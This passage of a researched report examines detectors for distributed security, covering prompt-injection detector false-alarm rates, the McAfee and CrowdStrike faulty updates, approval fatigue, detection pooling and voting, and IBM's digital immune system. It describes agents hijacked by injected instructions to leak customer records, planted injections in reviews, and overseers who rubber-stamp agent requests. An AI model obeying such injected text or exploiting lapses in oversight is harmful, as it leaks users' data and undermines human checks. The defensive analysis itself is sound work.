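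| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% | 0.5% / 10% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% | 23% / 19% |

PIGuard classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with very high confidence. Its false-alarm rate was 9.4% on ordinary documents, emails and web pages, and 29.5% on AgentDojo. Across all the detectors, false alarms on ordinary text did not predict false alarms on tool outputs. But detectors with many false alarms on one set of tasks tended to have many on the other set. A company can therefore learn a lot by running a detector on its own harmless records before letting it block anything.

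The best results are encouraging but can't show that any detector meets the one-in-a-million requirement. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model flagged none of the 1,872 harmless outputs, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.16% would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. At that rate, the million devices would produce 1.6 million false alarms a day. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is below one in a million would take about three million harmless outputs without a false alarm.

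Other tests gave worse results, partly because they used harder material:

- *PromptShield* (2025) tested PromptGuard, an earlier model, on a new dataset. It caught 22.8% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 2.9%, and only 12.8% when the researchers lowered that rate to 1%. PromptGuard's developers had reported 71% at the same rate on their own data.
- *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a combination of defences interfered with 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts, about one in 18. Most were texts that resembled instructions, such as technical manuals.
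- Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, chose harmless prompts about security because these are easy to mistake for attacks. A detector that did almost perfectly on ordinary test data flagged about a third of them. The researchers describe this as a stress test, so it does not estimate the rate in normal use.
- *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on long documents. When the task was to review academic papers, three flagged every harmless paper, while two flagged none but missed every attack. One detector, PIShield, flagged no harmless papers and still caught 66% of the attacks.
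- *From Detection to Decision* (2026) found that no method caught more than 12.5% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It concludes that none of them supports autonomous blocking on its mixed test set.

Training data can greatly affect how often a detector raises false alarms. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), a standard probe, which is a small classifier, flagged 80% of "clean twins" (harmless counterparts of the attacked examples) and 98% of harmless text that looked like an attack. A probe whose training data included such harmless examples flagged 17% and 11%. Those rates are still far too high for an automatic shutdown.

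One attack per million events may be too low an estimate for an agent that constantly reads text from strangers. The probe study assumes that 1% of tool outputs carry an attack. At that rate, if a detector caught every attack and had a false-alarm rate of 1%, about half of its alarms would be correct. If one output in 1,000 carried an attack, about 9% would be. Today's best detectors could therefore be useful on an agent's most exposed inputs, but running them on every event on every device would mostly interrupt harmless work.

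*Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring such harm with an "autoimmunity rate". Before an agent adopts a new defensive rule, a simulator would run the rule against a collection of harmless agent behaviour. The autoimmunity rate is the share of this behaviour that the rule blocks. For detectors that block whatever they flag, it is a false-alarm rate.

Shen and colleagues suggest rejecting any rule whose autoimmunity rate exceeds a threshold, typically between 1% and 5%. Even a 1% threshold is 10,000 times the rate required by the calculation above, and would allow ten wrongly blocked events a day on a device with 1,000 daily events. That threshold might be bearable for an agent that takes a few dozen actions a day and can try another way when one is blocked. Shen and colleagues also apply the threshold to certain combinations of defences, which is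 sensible because 20 rules that each block a different 1% of harmless behaviour would together block a fifth of it. They have not yet measured the autoimmunity rate in large experiments, and say methods for choosing the best threshold are underdeveloped.

### When nobody checks the alarm

A false alarm sent to an analyst wastes the analyst's time. If each one took five minutes, a million would occupy more than 10,000 analysts for a working day. In practice, most alarms would go unread, which would help attackers, but the devices would keep working. When the response is automatic, every false alarm interrupts legitimate activity.

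On 21 April 2010 the security company McAfee sent corporate customers a faulty update for its antivirus program. IT World Canada's *The McAfee update mess explained* reports that the update was supposed to find a minor virus, but it also matched svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to start properly. The antivirus program quarantined the file and, on some machines, deleted it. The PCs repeatedly crashed and restarted, and most lost their network connection. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) called the result a denial-of-service condition, the term used when an attacker makes a machine unusable.

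McAfee estimated that the fault affected less than half of one percent of its customers, according to AFP's *McAfee: rogue anti-virus slipped quality controls* (2010). But Deccan Herald's *McAfee antivirus program goes berserk* put the number of affected computers at thousands at least and possibly hundreds of thousands. A security expert told Dark Reading that one Swedish telephone company had reported 17,000 disabled machines (*Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout*, 2010). At the University of Michigan, nearly a third of the computers in the health system and medical school went down (Reed, *Software update shuts down thousands of University of Michigan Health System*, 2010). About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals stopped treating emergency patients without traumas, according to CBS News' *Anti-Virus Program Causes PC Reboot Mayhem*.

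McAfee blamed a recent change to its testing process. It told customers that its tests had not covered the affected versions of Windows and its antivirus program together. The update also spread fast because customers wanted protection from new viruses as soon as possible. John Pescatore, an analyst at Gartner, told IT World Canada that companies had routinely tested such updates themselves seven or eight years earlier but had since stopped.

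The antivirus program on each PC did three of the four jobs locally, finding the file, judging it and removing it without an order from McAfee. But the rule was central, so the same mistake occurred on every PC with the affected combination of software. The base-rate calculation does not account for false alarms that happen at the same time. A million false alarms are a nuisance if they interrupt different devices at different times, but they can close emergency rooms if they all occur within an hour. A faulty update also caused the much larger CrowdStrike outage of 2024.

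A company could require a person to approve each response, but people get used to approving. Axelsson cites research on power stations and factories suggesting that operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, and notes that nobody had run such experiments for intrusion detection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers were given a coding task and one of the agent's requests for permission was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands.

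Anthropic sells the automatic check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. They were also judging routine requests, not alarms. But the decline during a session is what Axelsson would have predicted, and a detector whose alarms are false 999 times out of 1,000 would make people even more used to clicking "approve".

### Alarms that an attacker provokes

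Attackers can also set off a defence on purpose, for example to tire the people who respond to its alarms. Axelsson cites a 1948 observation that burglars should tackle an electronic alarm while a building is in normal use, because the guards are then more used to false alarms. An attacker who can trigger alarms at will can create the same fatigue at any time.

If the response is automatic, an attacker can use the defence to do damage. Suppose a detector blocks every address that sends hostile traffic. An attacker who can forge addresses sends hostile traffic that appears to come from an important supplier, and the detector blocks the supplier.

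Language-model agents face a simpler version of this. Liu considers an attacker who can write a review on a booking site. A hotel's competitor could post a review containing an obvious prompt injection on the hotel's page, and every booking agent whose detector discards flagged pages would then discard that page. The competitor gains even if no agent would have obeyed the instruction. To prevent this, the detector would have to remove only the review and leave the rest of the page. Greater accuracy would not be enough, because the review does contain an injection.

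Liu writes that the measured false-alarm rates do not depend on the attacker. This is true of ordinary tool outputs, but an attacker who writes text to trigger a detector could make the rate in real use much higher. Ignoring repeated alarms would limit the damage, but it would create the same suppression dilemma that Gijsen and colleagues found with their Lymphocyte.

### Graded and reversible responses

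A detector that is often wrong can still be useful if its false alarms do little harm. Responding makes sense when precision (the share of alarms that are real attacks) multiplied by the harm a response prevents is greater than the share of alarms that are false multiplied by the harm a needless response does. At a precision of 0.1%, a response to a real attack has to prevent about 1,000 times as much harm as a needless response causes. This can easily be true of a one-minute delay, but is unlikely if the response takes a hospital's only medication database offline.

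Designers can therefore start with a mild response and move to stronger ones as the evidence grows.

| Response | Effect on an attack | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log | None, but investigators have evidence | Storage and perhaps some staff time |
| Slow down | Limits the damage per minute | The task takes longer |
| Isolate | Stops spread and theft over the network | Others can't use the machine until someone reconnects it |
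| Stop | Ends the activity on the machine | Unfinished work may be lost |

The designs discussed so far should slow suspect agents down more often, because this leaves time for a better check. If the agent in the opening case is copying 100 customer records a second, a detector could limit it to one a second while a slower model examines its recent actions. After a minute, the attacker has 60 records instead of 6,000. If the alarm was false, the agent has lost a minute, which most companies could tolerate at one false alarm per device per day. If each false alarm instead took half an hour to repair by hand, the million devices would need 500,000 hours of work every day.

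Claude Code uses a graded response. If a tool output looks like a prompt injection, the agent receives a warning along with it. If the agent then attempts a dangerous action, the system blocks that action but lets the agent look for another way to do its task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands over to a person, or ends the session if nobody is available.

Anthropic says blocking an action instead of ending the session makes false alarms "survivable". At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 checked actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if they are independent. Ending the session at every alarm would therefore cut short more than half of such sessions, while a blocked action usually requires only one retry. But a hijacked agent can also retry. If the check has a 5.7% chance of missing each attempt at data theft, it would miss at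 least one of three attempts about 16% of the time, again assuming independence.

A response also has to be easy to undo. A quarantined file can be moved back, but this is harder when the machine needs that file to receive the repair. Without svchost.exe, most of the affected PCs had no network connection, so McAfee's customers could not send them the repair, and technicians had to visit the machines one by one. Some PCs could not read USB drives either. Pescatore thought the program should have displayed a warning before it touched the file. A detector could also be designed not to remove anything the machine needs for its repair, and to leave one connection open for administrators when it blocks network traffic, though an attacker would then try to use that connection too.

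These measures limit the harm on each device, but they would not stop a million devices from making the same mistake at once. To prevent that, a company could pause automatic responses when, say, more than 1% of its machines act against the same file within a few minutes. This limit might have confined the McAfee fault to a small part of each network. But it would also have paused the machines' defences during an outbreak like Slammer, when many detectors should act against the same program at once. A detector that watches only its own machine can't distinguish a widespread false alarm from a real outbreak, or even detect that the limit has been reached.

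## Attacks that no single detector can see

A detector that watches one machine can also miss an attack because most of it happens elsewhere. Suppose the company in the opening case runs 100 agents, each of which normally reads about 100 customer records a day. Making one agent copy the whole customer table would set off its detector, so an attacker instead hides instructions in documents that all the agents read. Following these instructions, each agent adds three extra records a day to files it already sends out. The attacker gets 300 records a day, but each detector registers only a rise from 100 records to 103, which is unlikely to trigger an alert.

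An attacker can also divide the work into different steps. One agent copies a customer report into a shared folder, as it does most weeks. Another gives a supplier access to a folder, which is also routine. The two steps amount to theft only because they involve the same folder.

### Ten thousand visitors with three requests each

*SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) introduces a benchmark for attacks split into small portions among many participants. In its scenario, many visitors send valid requests to an online service and together map out what it contains. The service was artificial, modelled on a city's, and its answers could reveal which ticket numbers existed, how many permits began with certain characters, and some technical details about the server. Each visitor made only three requests, so a limit on requests per visitor would not have stopped them. No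 language model took part, and the visitors were scripts, which let the researchers control populations of up to 10,000.

A detector assigned to one visitor would have had only three ordinary requests to judge. The benchmark's detectors worked at the gateway, where all the traffic passed through. They divided the traffic into windows of up to 64 requests and measured, among other things, how many requests concerned something new and how much of the service's catalogue the requests covered. Ordinary visitors often ask about the same popular items, while a coordinated group can avoid repeating its members' work.

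The simplest detector added up these measurements with fixed weights. Another used two statistical models, one of harmless traffic and one of two known attacks, and calculated which model made the measurements more likely. A third, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), added up this kind of evidence over time:

C<sub>t</sub> = max(0, C<sub>t−1</sub> + e<sub>t</sub>)

Here e<sub>t</sub> is the evidence from window t, which is positive if the window looks more like an attack than harmless traffic. Ten windows with evidence of 0.5 each bring the total to 5, even if none of them would have raised an alarm alone. The total can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period can't offset evidence from a later attack. A hybrid version combined three kinds of score and subtracted 0.5 from each window's result before adding it to the total.

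| Detector | Known attacks caught (80 runs) | New attacks caught (200 runs) | False alarms (160 harmless runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 94% | 7.5% | 1 |
| Two statistical models | 100% | 3% | 0 |
| CUSUM | 75% | 20.5% | 2 |
| Hybrid CUSUM | 49% | 21.5% | 1 |

The detector with a perfect score on known attacks caught only six of the 200 new ones. The attackers avoided the technical details, imitated individual visitors' habits, mixed in popular requests, slowed down, or hid among four times as many harmless visitors. Accumulating evidence helped, but even the best detector missed almost four out of five attacks.

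Hybrid CUSUM did much better against large populations. It caught none of the attacks by 10 or 100 visitors, 31% of those by 1,000 and 86% of those by 10,000. One likely reason is that 30,000 requests fill about 470 windows, while 30 requests fill two, which leaves little to accumulate. It was also slow, with a median delay of 36 seconds compared with about one second for plain CUSUM. Plain CUSUM caught 53% of attacks by 100 visitors, 34% by 1,000 and 57% by 10,000, so it did not improve steadily with size.

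Removing evidence about which visitors explored which parts of the catalogue raised one combined detector's detection rate from 8.2% to 28.9%. The researchers had also expected this evidence to help, and they report the result as negative.

Tavakkoli and colleagues also show that some attacks are undetectable at the gateway. If attack traffic and harmless traffic have identical statistical distributions there, no rule can do better than guessing. The agent that stole data through an ordinary email to a supplier escaped detection for the same reason. The researchers therefore recommend combining detection with other measures, such as stricter authorisation or answers that reveal less.

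The benchmark is good evidence that combined records can reveal an attack that individual records don't. But a central gateway observed all the traffic, so the results don't show that separate detectors could have found the attacks by exchanging information. The detectors also took no action, and the researchers tested them on only one service.

### What pooling adds and one bit loses

The example of the 100 agents lets us calculate how much sensitivity is lost by using separate detectors. Suppose the number of records each agent reads per day is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and the agents vary independently. Three extra records are then a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, which is barely detectable in a single agent.

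Together, the agents read about 10,000 records a day. The standard deviation of this total is only 100, because busy agents and quiet ones partly cancel out. The theft adds 300 records, or three standard deviations. In general, pooling n independent detectors multiplies the shift, measured in standard deviations, by √n.

Now suppose each detector sends only one bit to report whether its agent read more than 110 records, one standard deviation above average. On a normal day, about 15.9 of the 100 detectors report a high count, with a standard deviation of 3.7. During the theft, about 24.2 do. The difference is 2.3 standard deviations, so a single bit from each detector preserves most of the signal.

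The table compares the arrangements at the same overall false-alarm rate of 1.2% a day. The one-bit arrangement has this rate when it raises an alarm if at least 25 detectors report a high count.

| Arrangement | Chance of detecting the theft on a given day |
|---|---|
| One detector alone | 2.6% |
| 100 detectors, any of which can raise the alarm alone | 4% |
| 100 detectors that share one bit each | 46% |
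| 100 detectors that share their exact counts | 77% |

The second row matters most for Morris's proposal. A hundred detectors working separately are hardly better than one, because each needs a very high alarm threshold to keep the total number of false alarms down.

Tenney and Sandell began the mathematical study of this problem in 1981 with two sensors that each made its own decision. In later versions, sensors send short messages to a "fusion centre", which makes the final decision. Tsitsiklis reviews the theory in *Decentralized Detection*. When there are two possibilities and the sensors' observations are independent given which one is true, the best each sensor can do is compare its evidence with a threshold and send the result. For the agents, that means comparing the number of records with a cut-off.

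A detector that both acts and shares needs a low threshold for telling others and a much higher one for acting alone. Tsitsiklis points out that a sensor's ideal message may be a very poor local decision. If the detectors use a threshold of 101.5 records instead of 110, and the group raises an alarm at 56 high counts, the detection rate rises from 46% to about 54%, with slightly fewer false alarms. But on a normal day 44% of the detectors would report a high count, and nobody would want all of those to cut off their agents.

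Chamberland and Veeravalli (2007) explain in *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* that, in many detection problems, the first few bits of a measurement contain most of its useful information. For a fixed signal in bell-curve noise, as in this example, the first bit contains more than half of it. A network that can send only a limited number of bits therefore does better with many one-bit sensors than with fewer detailed ones. With the cut-off at 101.5, about 157 one-bit detectors would match 100 that share exact counts.

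These results depend heavily on independence, which may fail if, for example, all the agents are busy at the end of a month. If the correlation between any two agents' daily counts is 0.01, the pooled signal falls from 3 standard deviations to 2.1. At 0.05 it falls to 1.2, and adding more agents barely helps. Tsitsiklis also shows that without independence, even finding the best rules for two sensors can be computationally intractable.

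The theft through the shared folder is harder still to detect. Neither step is unusual, so counting high readings would not catch it. The detectors would have to share folder names, and somebody would have to know in advance that the names mattered. A central log has an advantage here, because an analyst can search the original records for something that nobody had thought of when the detectors were built.

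Tests on recorded traffic show a smaller benefit than the calculation does. The master's thesis *Decentralized Learning Towards Passport-Grade Anomaly Detection* (Constantinescu, 2025) gave each of 47 servers its own detector and had them share compact numerical summaries instead of logs. Sharing raised the chance that a period with an attack scores higher than a harmless one from about 0.936 to 0.95. Attacks had reached only ten of the servers, and the detectors working alone were already good, so there was less to gain than with an attack designed to look harmless everywhere.

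### Sharing without a fusion centre

A fusion centre is a single point of failure. *Distributed Detection in Ad Hoc Networks Through Quantized Consensus* (2016) studies sensors that work without one. Each sensor exchanges single bits with its immediate neighbours and has no information about the network's shape except that it is connected. The paper notes that such a network can never outperform a centre that has all the observations.

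How the messages travel also matters. Suppose each sensor passes one bit to the next in a chain, and the last one decides. Tsitsiklis shows that if there is a limit to how strongly any single observation can favour one answer, the error rate never falls below a certain level, however long the chain. With a fusion centre, the error rate falls exponentially as sensors are added. The chain does worse because each sensor's one bit has to summarise all the earlier observations as well as its own.

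Gossip avoids long chains. In each round, every machine starts one short exchange with a randomly chosen peer. If machines only pass a warning on, the number that have it can at most double in each round, so reaching a million machines takes at least 20 rounds (2<sup>20</sup> is just over a million). Many later exchanges are with machines that already have the warning, so it actually takes about 34 rounds. If machines also ask their peers for warnings, it takes about 17. With one round a second, either method could warn most machines before a worm like Slammer had infected 1% of its victims, provided that a detector recognised the first infection.

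Machines can also use gossip to calculate an average. When two machines exchange numbers, both replace their own with the average of the two. This leaves the overall average unchanged, and each round roughly halves the variance between machines. After ten rounds, each of the 100 detectors would typically be within 0.3 records of the true average. The theft raises that average by three records, while ordinary variation moves it by about one, so every detector would have nearly all the pooled evidence without a central machine.

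Gossip spreads false information as quickly as true information. Voting protocols are designed for networks that contain hostile nodes, which can send anything to anyone. To tolerate f hostile nodes, the standard protocols need at least 3f + 1 nodes. With four nodes, one of them hostile, the others have to act on three votes because the hostile node may never vote. Any two groups of three share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest. Since an honest node doesn't support two contradictory decisions, only one can win. With three nodes, two groups of two might share only the hostile node, which could support both decisions.

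Classic protocols of this kind have every node send messages to every other. That is about 10,000 messages per step for 100 nodes and a trillion for a million nodes, so voting suits small groups. These protocols guarantee that honest nodes agree, but the nodes can still agree on a wrong answer. In the 100-agent example, a majority vote would miss the theft, because only about 24 detectors report a high count while it is happening. To detect it, the group has to compare the number of high counts with the 16 it expects on a normal day.

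A third approach is to send evidence that recipients can check. In Vigilante, a defence against worms that Costa and colleagues presented in 2005, some machines ran programs under close observation to detect when data from the network was about to take control of a program. An alert contained the messages responsible, and a recipient could replay them to an isolated copy of its own program. If the messages took control of the copy as described, the alert was true, whoever had sent it. The recipient then built its own filter against the attack.

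Replaying the attack takes computing time for every alert, but it requires neither a vote nor trust in the sender. It works only if the attack can be reproduced. If an attacker steals three records from each of 100 agents, no single message does noticeable harm when replayed. Replay would also be weaker evidence for a language model, which may follow the instructions in a poisoned document in one run but not in the next.

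### Voting at industrial gateways

Singh, Roy and Agrawal (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Swarms for Autonomous Grid Security in Industrial IoT*, tested voting for factory networks. They put a software agent on each gateway, a small computer that connects a group of machines to the network. The agent combines a statistical check, a neural network and 1,247 known attack patterns into a threat score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds 0.45, the other gateways check the same evidence against their own data. A gateway's response counts for more if the gateway is close to the threat and has a good record. If the weighted average exceeds 0.75 and enough gateways have responded, all the gateways quarantine the suspect device.

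The test used real computers in an imitation factory, and the researchers ran no trial in a working one. Raspberry Pis emulated 2,000 industrial devices, and 25 small PCs served as gateways. Normal traffic came from 30 days of recordings at a car plant, and the researchers generated the attacks themselves. They acknowledge that a detector could learn to tell real traffic from artificial traffic instead of harmless traffic from attacks, and they adjusted the artificial traffic to reduce this risk.

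The system's average response time was 0.85 milliseconds. Snort, a widely used intrusion detector, took 120 milliseconds when it ran separately on each gateway and 850 milliseconds when it ran in the cloud. But these systems also detect attacks differently. The fairest comparison, as Singh and colleagues say, is with their own agents without voting. Voting raised accuracy from 88.7% to 98.8% and response time from 0.62 to 0.85 milliseconds.

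The response times are hard to accept. The paper defines response time as starting when the attack starts, yet the neural network analyses traffic in ten-second steps. The paper also reports an average response of 4.2 milliseconds with an artificial network delay of 50 milliseconds. If that delay applied to messages between gateways, an agent could not request a vote and receive an answer that quickly. By default, an agent also stops collecting votes after half a millisecond. The reported times may cover only the computation done once the evidence is available.

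The false-alarm rate with 2,000 devices was 3.8%. If the gateways checked each device once an hour, they would quarantine devices needlessly about 1,800 times a day.

The design also doesn't address divided attacks. A vote begins only after one gateway's score exceeds 0.45, and it succeeds only if the weighted average exceeds 0.75. The other gateways can confirm a threat that one has already detected, much as a two-of-three vote does on a single device. An attacker can avoid triggering a vote by dividing the attack so that every gateway's score stays below 0.45.

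The researchers tested resistance to hostile gateways by having some gateways vote at random. Accuracy was still 95.4% with 30% of the gateways hostile, and 89.2% with 40%. But random voting is a weak attack, and the researchers list smarter adversaries as an open problem.

Hostile gateways could block quarantines by voting against them. With 25 gateways, the protocol is supposed to tolerate eight hostile ones. Suppose all votes have equal weight, the 17 honest gateways are certain of an attack and give it a score of 1, and the eight hostile ones give it 0. The average is 17/25, or 0.68, which is below the 0.75 needed to quarantine the device. Even seven hostile gateways could block every quarantine. The paper's argument for the protocol covers only hostile votes in favour of a quarantine, which are much easier to resist. Poor voting records would eventually reduce the hostile gateways' influence,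 but they might already have protected a serious attack by then.

The gateway that calls the vote also counts it and announces the result. The paper describes no way for the others to check the count, so a captured gateway could apparently announce the result of a vote that never took place and have a healthy device quarantined.

### False reports, fake identities and captured detectors

The arrangements differ greatly in how much damage one false report can do. If the 100 detectors share exact counts, a single captured detector that reports 400 records instead of 100 raises the average by three, as much as the theft does. Three captured detectors can hide the theft by reporting zero. In a gossip network, a captured detector can do more damage because it can reinsert its false number after every exchange.

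One-bit messages limit the damage captured detectors can do, because a message with less information gives an attacker less room to lie. An attacker would need about ten captured detectors that always report a high count to imitate the theft. Hiding it completely would take about 34 that never report a high count, though ten of these would already cut the detection rate from 46% to about 25%. Detectors that share exact counts could get some of the same protection by ignoring any part of a report that is far outside the normal range.

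An attacker can invent new detectors instead of capturing real ones. This is a Sybil attack, in which one participant poses as many. A vote among 25 honest gateways can tolerate up to 12 hostile additions, so 13 fake identities defeat the guarantee. Singh and colleagues halve the weight of a new agent's vote for its first 24 hours. That slows the attack, but an attacker can wait a day, or vote honestly for months to build a good record. Agents' records also depend on investigations after each incident or on human validation, so the vote still relies partly on people. A company can keep fake identities out by giving each genuine detector its own cryptographic key, but whoever issues the keys becomes a target.

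| Method | Main cost | False reports | Fake identities | Captured detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | About 17 to 34 short exchanges per machine to reach a million | Spread as fast as true ones | No protection | No protection |
| Voting with 3f + 1 nodes | Many messages, and a wait for answers | Cannot split the honest nodes if at most f are hostile | Fails unless someone controls membership | Tolerates up to f |
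| Alerts that recipients can check | A replay for each alert | Fail the check | Can only waste computing time | Can withhold alerts but can't make false ones pass |

Alerts that recipients can check protect best against lies, but they cover the fewest attacks. A defence could combine the methods by spreading checkable alerts through gossip and voting only on threats that nobody can reproduce. Recipients would still need to limit how many alerts they check from each sender, since an attacker could flood them with false ones.

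Many designs assume that participants are honest. Constantinescu assumes that every server runs unmodified detection software that attackers can't tamper with, and the design in the thesis does not protect against an attacker who slowly corrupts the shared summaries. Sathyavageeswaran, Nath and colleagues (2026) state the assumption of honesty explicitly in *Infrastructure-Aware Runtime Protection of Co-Deployed AI Services at the Industrial Edge*. Their design protects AI services in factories from overload, not from attackers. Each service calculates how urgently it needs protection and sends this score to its peers. When a computer is overloaded, the services with the highest scores move to another machine first, and less important ones may have to stop.

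A service that exaggerates its score could therefore take resources from one that controls a valve. The researchers write that the system relies on honest scores and that defending against hostile peers "is hard". They have not yet tested the design on hardware. A defence against hostile peers would need to check each score independently of the service that reports it, for example against the computer's own measurements of delay and temperature. That would help with overload, which other programs can measure, but only if the computer's measurements could be trusted.

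An attacker can poison shared alerts even when every report is true. Suppose an attacker puts a prompt injection inside a standard paragraph that appears in most suppliers' invoices. A detector finds the injection and sends the other detectors a pattern to block. If it uses that paragraph as the pattern, every company that adopts it will block legitimate invoices. Voting on whether there was an attack, or replaying it, wouldn't reveal the problem because the attack was real. To prevent this, each recipient would also have to test the pattern on its own harmless documents before using it.

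## What deployed security systems show

In the 1990s IBM built a system that tested each new virus pattern on harmless software before any customer received it. IBM called it an immune system, and it later became part of a commercial product. It divided the four jobs (sensing, deciding, responding and setting the rules) between customers' machines and the vendor, as the security programs that companies run today do.

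### IBM's digital immune system

The original idea was more decentralised than the product. Bussa's *The Future of Fighting Viruses* traces it to David Chess, an IBM researcher who in 1991 imagined workstations that would detect new viruses, extract patterns from them and report to a central clearing house. In an early design, computers signalled each other when they found a virus. By 1996 IBM was moving towards doing the analysis in its own laboratory.

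*Blueprint for a computer immune system* (Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues, 1997) describes the prototype's antivirus software, which ran on each PC and kept a fingerprint of less than 100 bytes for every program. If a program changed, the software tried to rebuild the original from the changed file and the fingerprint. This usually works for a virus, because most viruses preserve the program they infect so that it keeps running and nobody notices. It fails for a legitimate update, which changes too much of the program. The software could therefore distinguish an infection from an update, whereas negative selection treats both as non-self.

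IBM reported that this method caught over 99% of infections by viruses that leave their host intact, with no confirmed false alarm since 1994. But it protected only programs that the PC had recorded while they were clean. The system used other methods against macro viruses, which hide in documents, and recognised only 65% of new ones.

When a PC found a suspicious file that it could not identify, it sent a copy to IBM through the customer's administrator. Computers in IBM's laboratory ran the file in isolation and got the virus to infect decoy programs. The software located the virus's code by comparing infected and clean decoys. Using statistics from about 20,000 clean programs, it then chose a string of 16 to 24 bytes that was unlikely to occur in ordinary software, and checked that the string matched none of those programs. The laboratory acted like a thymus in screening strings against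 clean programs, and like a lymph node in receiving evidence from many places. It sent the string to the PC that had supplied the sample, then to other machines in the same company and to IBM's other customers.

Kephart and colleagues analysed viruses centrally because the analysis needed a lot of computing power, developing for one kind of machine was easier, and the software required a database of infected files, which would have been risky to copy to every PC. They thought it might eventually be better to analyse viruses on each PC, partly because different computers could then use different patterns for the same virus.

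The prototype took less than two minutes to produce a cure for most viruses that infect programs, and about five for a macro virus, not counting the time to send the sample and return the cure. Later reports gave longer times. *Automated Virus Busters* (MIT Technology Review, 2000) reports that Symantec's staff needed six hours to produce a cure for the Melissa virus in March 1999, and that IBM's system could do it in 40 minutes. Symantec claims in a fact sheet that it resolved Melissa in less than an hour without the new system. None of these times comes from an independent test. Even 40 minutes would have been too long for Slammer, which reached more than 90% of its victims within ten minutes.

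The hardest problem was the number of requests, since an outbreak could multiply the samples sent for analysis by up to 1,000. IBM put gateways between the customers and the laboratory. If a gateway recognised a sample, it returned the existing cure at once, so only new files went on to the laboratory. This reduced the bottleneck without letting the gateways write rules.

IBM first demonstrated the system in public in October 1997 (Los Angeles Times, 1997). Symantec licensed it in 1999 and began selling it in Norton AntiVirus in October 2000. The main benefit, according to ESJ's *IBM, Symantec Team Automates Anti-Virus Efforts* (1999), was that a cure for one customer would go to every other user. Bussa thought highly of the system but noted that it could not restore files a virus had overwritten, and that a single analysis centre was an obvious target. Current products still combine local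 detection with central analysis and shared updates.

### Endpoint protection today

Endpoint protection is security software that runs on PCs and servers and usually connects to the vendor's cloud service. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how its product, Falcon, can detect and respond to attacks on each machine using rules that CrowdStrike supplies. A program on the machine, called a sensor, stores recent activity locally, looks for signs of an attack, and can stop a malicious process or prevent malware from being written to disk. Its machine-learning models arrive with new versions of the program. Analysts also write patterns of suspicious behaviour, which CrowdStrike sends out separately as small files so that it can respond to new attacks without changing the program.

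In November 2022, Microsoft added automatic attack disruption, a more centralised kind of response, for its enterprise customers. It combines evidence from devices, user accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, then identifies which devices and accounts the attacker controls. Protected devices can then carry out the response themselves, for example by refusing all communication with a compromised machine or blocking a stolen account. Because the system combines evidence from several sources, it can connect steps that separate detectors would classify as harmless.

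Microsoft reports that these containment actions have a precision of at least 99%, based on its own judgement of which actions were correct. A detector that judged single events would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100 million to match that if one event in a million were an attack. Microsoft's task is easier because it judges whole incidents. Its overview gives no detection rate, and a system can achieve high precision by acting only in the clearest cases.

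The design also limits the harm from mistakes. Microsoft first runs new detection rules in audit mode, then releases them gradually. Staff can undo every automatic action. An isolated device stays connected to the security services needed to investigate and repair it. Most of the PCs disabled by McAfee's faulty update in 2010 had no such connection.

### Independent tests of 2025 and 2026

AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing institute, ran 50 attacks against each of 12 products for its *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test* (2025). In each attack, the testers first tried to gain a foothold on one machine. If the product didn't stop them, they tried to spread through the network, and then to steal data or do damage.

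The products automatically stopped between 74% and 100% of attacks in the first phase, with an average of 90.5%. Only Bitdefender stopped all 50 in that phase. By the end of the second phase, ten products had stopped every attack and the other two had stopped 94%. Those two stopped the remaining attacks in the third phase.

Almost one attack in ten therefore got past the first phase, whereas detectors can miss only about 2% of infections to contain a worm like Slammer. The comparison is rough because the testers used targeted attacks rather than a self-copying worm. The products could also respond in the later phases, although an attack stopped in the second phase may already have reached another machine.

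AV-Comparatives also estimated what each product's needless blocking and reporting would cost a company. It rated these costs as zero for seven products, low for two, moderate for two and high for one. These categories can't be converted into false-alarm rates.

AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026) reports counts of false alarms. It tested 16 products on 200 attacks from the web and 1,000 malicious files. The table shows five of the products.

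| Product | Web attacks blocked (of 200) | Malicious files stopped | False alarms in the web test | False alarms on uncommon or non-business software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic | 200 | 100% | 6 | 31–65 |
| Bitdefender | 200 | 99.5% | 2 | 0–5 |
| Microsoft | 198 | 99.3% | 0 | 0–5 |
| ManageEngine | 196 | 99.6% | 16 | 31–65 |
| SenseOn | 191 | 98.2% | 1 | 6–15 |

Elastic stopped everything but raised many false alarms on unusual programs. Bitdefender detected nearly as much with far fewer false alarms, so good detection doesn't require many of them. None of the 16 products raised an alarm on common business software. The last column matters more to a company that writes its own programs, since the vendor won't be familiar with them. The published results don't include the number of harmless items tested, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate to compare with the one-in-a-million requirement.

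A product that stops all 200 attacks in a test could still miss about 1.5% of attacks in the long run. AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026) reports that after 400 attacks, Elastic and Bitdefender had fallen from 100% to 99.8%, or one miss each. Kaspersky also scored 99.8%.

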